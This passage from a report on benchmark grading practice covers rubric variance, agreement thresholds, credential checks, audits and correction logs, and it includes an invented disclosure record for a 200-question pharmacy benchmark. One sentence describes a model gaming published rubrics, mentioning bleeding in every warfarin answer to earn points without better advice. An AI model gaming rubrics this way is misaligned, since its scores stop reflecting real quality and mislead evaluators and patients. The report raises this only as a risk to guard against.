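Suppose a second pharmacist writes rubrics for 40 random questions out of 200, without seeing the first set. The same graders then score the same answers with both. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and both rubrics contribute equally, the standard deviation from the choice of rubric is:

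0.20 / √2 ≈ 0.14 for one task, and 0.14 / √200 ≈ 0.01 for the average of 200 tasks

The choice of rubric would then add about one percentage point of uncertainty to the average, if the differences are independent across tasks. They may not be, because one pharmacist may be stricter throughout. Averaging the differences over the 40 questions would test for this, but the standard error of that average is 0.20 / √40, or about 0.03, so the test could miss a gap of less than about six percentage points.

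#### Agreement thresholds set in advance

A team that chooses its threshold after calculating kappa can call almost any result acceptable. EnterpriseVal avoids this by setting a minimum kappa of 0.6 in advance. A measure with a lower kappa is excluded from the decision about the system until a revised rubric meets the minimum.

However, repeated attempts can make a poor rubric pass by luck. Suppose a rubric's true kappa is 0.5, half of the answers pass, and two graders judge 100 answers. They need to agree on about 80 answers to reach 0.6, and on average they will agree on 75. The chance of reaching 80 is about 15%. If the team rewords the rubric without improving it and tries again on new answers, the chance of passing at least once in three rounds is:

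1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39

Reporting every round would let readers see how many attempts the team needed. The team could also limit the number of rounds in advance, or require the final rubric to pass again with new graders.

A single threshold may also be unfair to difficult tasks. Elangovan and colleagues warn that disagreement over a rare verdict can lower kappa or alpha sharply while raw agreement barely changes. They cite an average alpha of 0.62 in studies of generated text, so the common minimum of 0.667 would rule out many of those studies. A team under pressure to meet the threshold could drop the criteria that need the most judgment, such as whether an answer conveys the right urgency, and keep those about wording or length. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of criterion would make this harder to hide.

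### Confirming expertise without publishing names

Readers can check an expert's background only if they know who the expert is, but graders have good reasons to stay anonymous. A company may dislike their verdicts, or an employer may object to a second job. STREAM requires reports to state graders' qualifications but lets them omit details likely to identify the graders.

An independent body, such as a university office or a professional association, could check credentials privately. It would work as follows:

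1. Each applicant sends an identity document and licence number to the independent body, not to the benchmark team.
2. The body matches the person to the document and the licence to the public register.
3. It gives each person a code, which the team uses in all its records.
4. It signs a public statement of how many graders passed, which licences they held, and on what date.
5. During the grading, it repeats the identity check on some graders without notice.

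Similarly, STREAM already lets a company withhold a sensitive detail from its report if an independent party, such as an AI security institute, sees the detail and confirms the relevant facts. McCaslin and colleagues designed this arrangement mainly for security risks, but it would suit credentials too.

The checker must not have a stake in the result. A recruitment firm that earns a fee for every grader it supplies has a reason to approve doubtful applicants. Descriptions of annotators from small groups also need extra care, because "a poison-control pharmacist in Iceland" might identify one person even without a name. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not push researchers to collect sensitive personal data they do not need. Annotators' age, gender and political views may matter for a benchmark of hate speech, but not for one about drug interactions.

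Another objection is that requiring credentials excludes capable people. A pharmacist who trained abroad may have no local licence, and an experienced nurse may know more about some medicines than a newly qualified pharmacist. A team could admit applicants who hold a licence or pass a supervised test on sample answers, then give both groups the same gold questions. If the unlicensed graders are just as accurate, the licence requirement has little value for that task. If a subject has no reliable gold questions, a licence may still be the best available evidence of expertise.

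### Letting outsiders check the scores

Releasing each grader's verdicts would let readers recalculate agreement, see whether one grader was unusually strict, and find cases where only one expert noticed a danger. It would also help anyone trying to repeat the study. In one of the ReproHum studies, the lack of individual answers made it harder to explain why a result had changed. Codes can replace graders' names, but the team should check written comments for personal details before releasing them.

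An outside expert can check the graders' accuracy by regrading a random sample without seeing the original verdicts. If the expert finds that 8 of 100 verdicts were wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The benchmark team should not choose the sample, because it might pick the easiest cases.

The auditor may miss errors too. EnterpriseVal measures how well human reviewers do by planting defects and counting how many they find. If the auditor catches 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75%, then the 8 real errors found suggest a true total of about 11 (8 / 0.75). This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that the auditor raised no false alarms.

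#### Keeping the answers out of training data

Publishing every rubric helps outsiders find mistakes, but it also lets developers train a model on exactly what earns points. A model could learn to mention bleeding in every answer about warfarin without getting better at giving advice.

The network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. NIST launched a program in 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from finding faults in them. FutureHouse could challenge answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public.

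A team could publish a random sample of rubrics and give an auditor access to the rest. With 20 published rubrics, a fault that affects 10% of all rubrics has an 88% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.9²⁰). A fault that affects 1% has an 18% chance, so the auditor would still need to look for rare but dangerous errors. Once new models might have seen the published questions in training, the team would have to exclude those questions from later scores or report results on them separately.

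#### Correcting mistakes in public

Benchmarks also need a way to handle errors that people find later. On the Evaluation Cards site, readers can report a wrong or missing number if they provide a source. The EvalEval Coalition runs the project and keeps versions of the corrections.

The network recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. Readers cannot judge from a version number alone how much a correction matters, so a useful log would also include the date, the reason, and every model's score before and after the correction.

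### A disclosure record for 200 medical answers

Suppose a paper about a benchmark of 200 medical answers describes its grading in two sentences: "Medical experts wrote the rubrics and graded all 200 answers. Agreement between graders was high." Both sentences could be true, but they are not a complete record. The table gives a complete record for this invented benchmark and shows who could confirm each part.

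| Item | Record | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 drawn at random from 3,100 that patients sent to a pharmacy helpline | The team |
| Rubric writers | Four licensed pharmacists, each with at least five years in practice, wrote 50 rubrics each, with 1,000 criteria in total | A university office, for the licences |
| Pilot | The writers tried every rubric on an older model's answers and reworded 140 criteria | The team |
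| Second rubrics | Another pharmacist wrote rubrics for 40 random questions. The average score was 61% with the first set and 58% with the second | The auditor |
| Graders | Six people who had not written rubrics, with three for each answer. Nineteen had applied through an open call | The team |
| Graders' expertise | Five licensed pharmacists and one who trained abroad and has no local licence. All six got at least 34 of 40 sample verdicts right in a supervised test | The university office |
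| Working conditions | $90 an hour, a median of 8 minutes per answer, no chatbots, model's name hidden | The team |
| Agreement | 87% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.71, against a minimum of 0.667 set in advance. Alpha was 0.48 for criteria about urgency | Any reader, from the released verdicts |
| Disagreements | Majority vote, except that a senior pharmacist decided 22 cases in which only one grader saw a danger | Any reader, for the votes |
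| Evaluation set-up | Exact model version, date, full prompt, default effort, one attempt, no web search | Anyone with access to that version |
| Result | 62%, with a 95% interval of 58.5% to 65.5%. Twenty-one answers met every criterion | Any reader |
| Audit | An outside pharmacist regraded 100 random verdicts and found 8 wrong | The auditor |
| Released material | All 3,000 individual verdicts under grader codes, the weights, and 20 random rubrics | Any reader |
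| Interests | No writer, grader or funder works for the model's developer | The team |
| Corrections | Version 1.1.0 fixed three rubrics that accepted naproxen with warfarin. The score fell from 62.4% to 62.0% | Any reader, from the log |

Saying only that "agreement was high" hides the most worrying figure in the record, an alpha of 0.48 for whether an answer conveyed the right urgency. Pharmacists often disagreed about this, and it is the part of an answer most likely to affect whether a patient seeks help in time. Even the overall alpha of 0.71 would support only tentative conclusions by the usual convention in social science.

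The fuller record also lets readers judge the second set of rubrics. Its average is three points lower, but with only 40 questions, chance could easily explain a gap of that size. The wrong verdicts found in the audit are a more serious concern, because if most of them were too generous, the true score could be several points below 62%. The team should therefore also report whether each wrong verdict was too generous or too harsh.

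Readers still have to trust the team on several entries. A dishonest team could invent the helpline or the pilot, but it would have to make a specific false statement that a former colleague or grader could contradict.

#### What the extra checks would cost

Writing 200 rubrics at half an hour each takes 100 hours. Grading 200 answers three times, at 8 minutes per grading, takes another 80. Writing the second set of 40 rubrics would take 20 hours, grading with them 16, and the audit about 13. These checks add 49 hours to the original 180, an increase of 27%, and cost about $4,400 at the graders' rate. The licence checks and the test would cost extra.

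An audit takes more time when each judgment is slow. A GDPval comparison takes over an hour, so auditing 100 comparisons would take more than 100 hours for each model. That is only about 5% of the time needed for the model's 1,980 original comparisons. Disclosure alone takes much less work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria.

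Model graders can reduce the cost of grading itself. RAND found that in several cases a model using a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Because that comparison was with non-experts, it does not show that a model could replace the six pharmacists, and a team would still need some of the pharmacists' verdicts to check the model's.

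Another way to limit costs is to require more checks only when mistakes would do more harm. Ali and colleagues rate a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of its errors from 1 to 4, then average the two and round up to get the system's level. Level 1 requires grading at least 100 units of output, such as sentences. Level 2 adds agreement statistics, confidence intervals and repeated runs, and level 4 adds independent validation.

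This formula can set too low a level for medical advice. A chatbot that only answers questions has an autonomy rating of 0, so even with the maximum rating of 4 for consequences, it needs only level 2, which doesn't require independent validation. But a patient who follows its advice on warfarin could be seriously harmed. Using the higher of the two ratings would put the chatbot at level 4.
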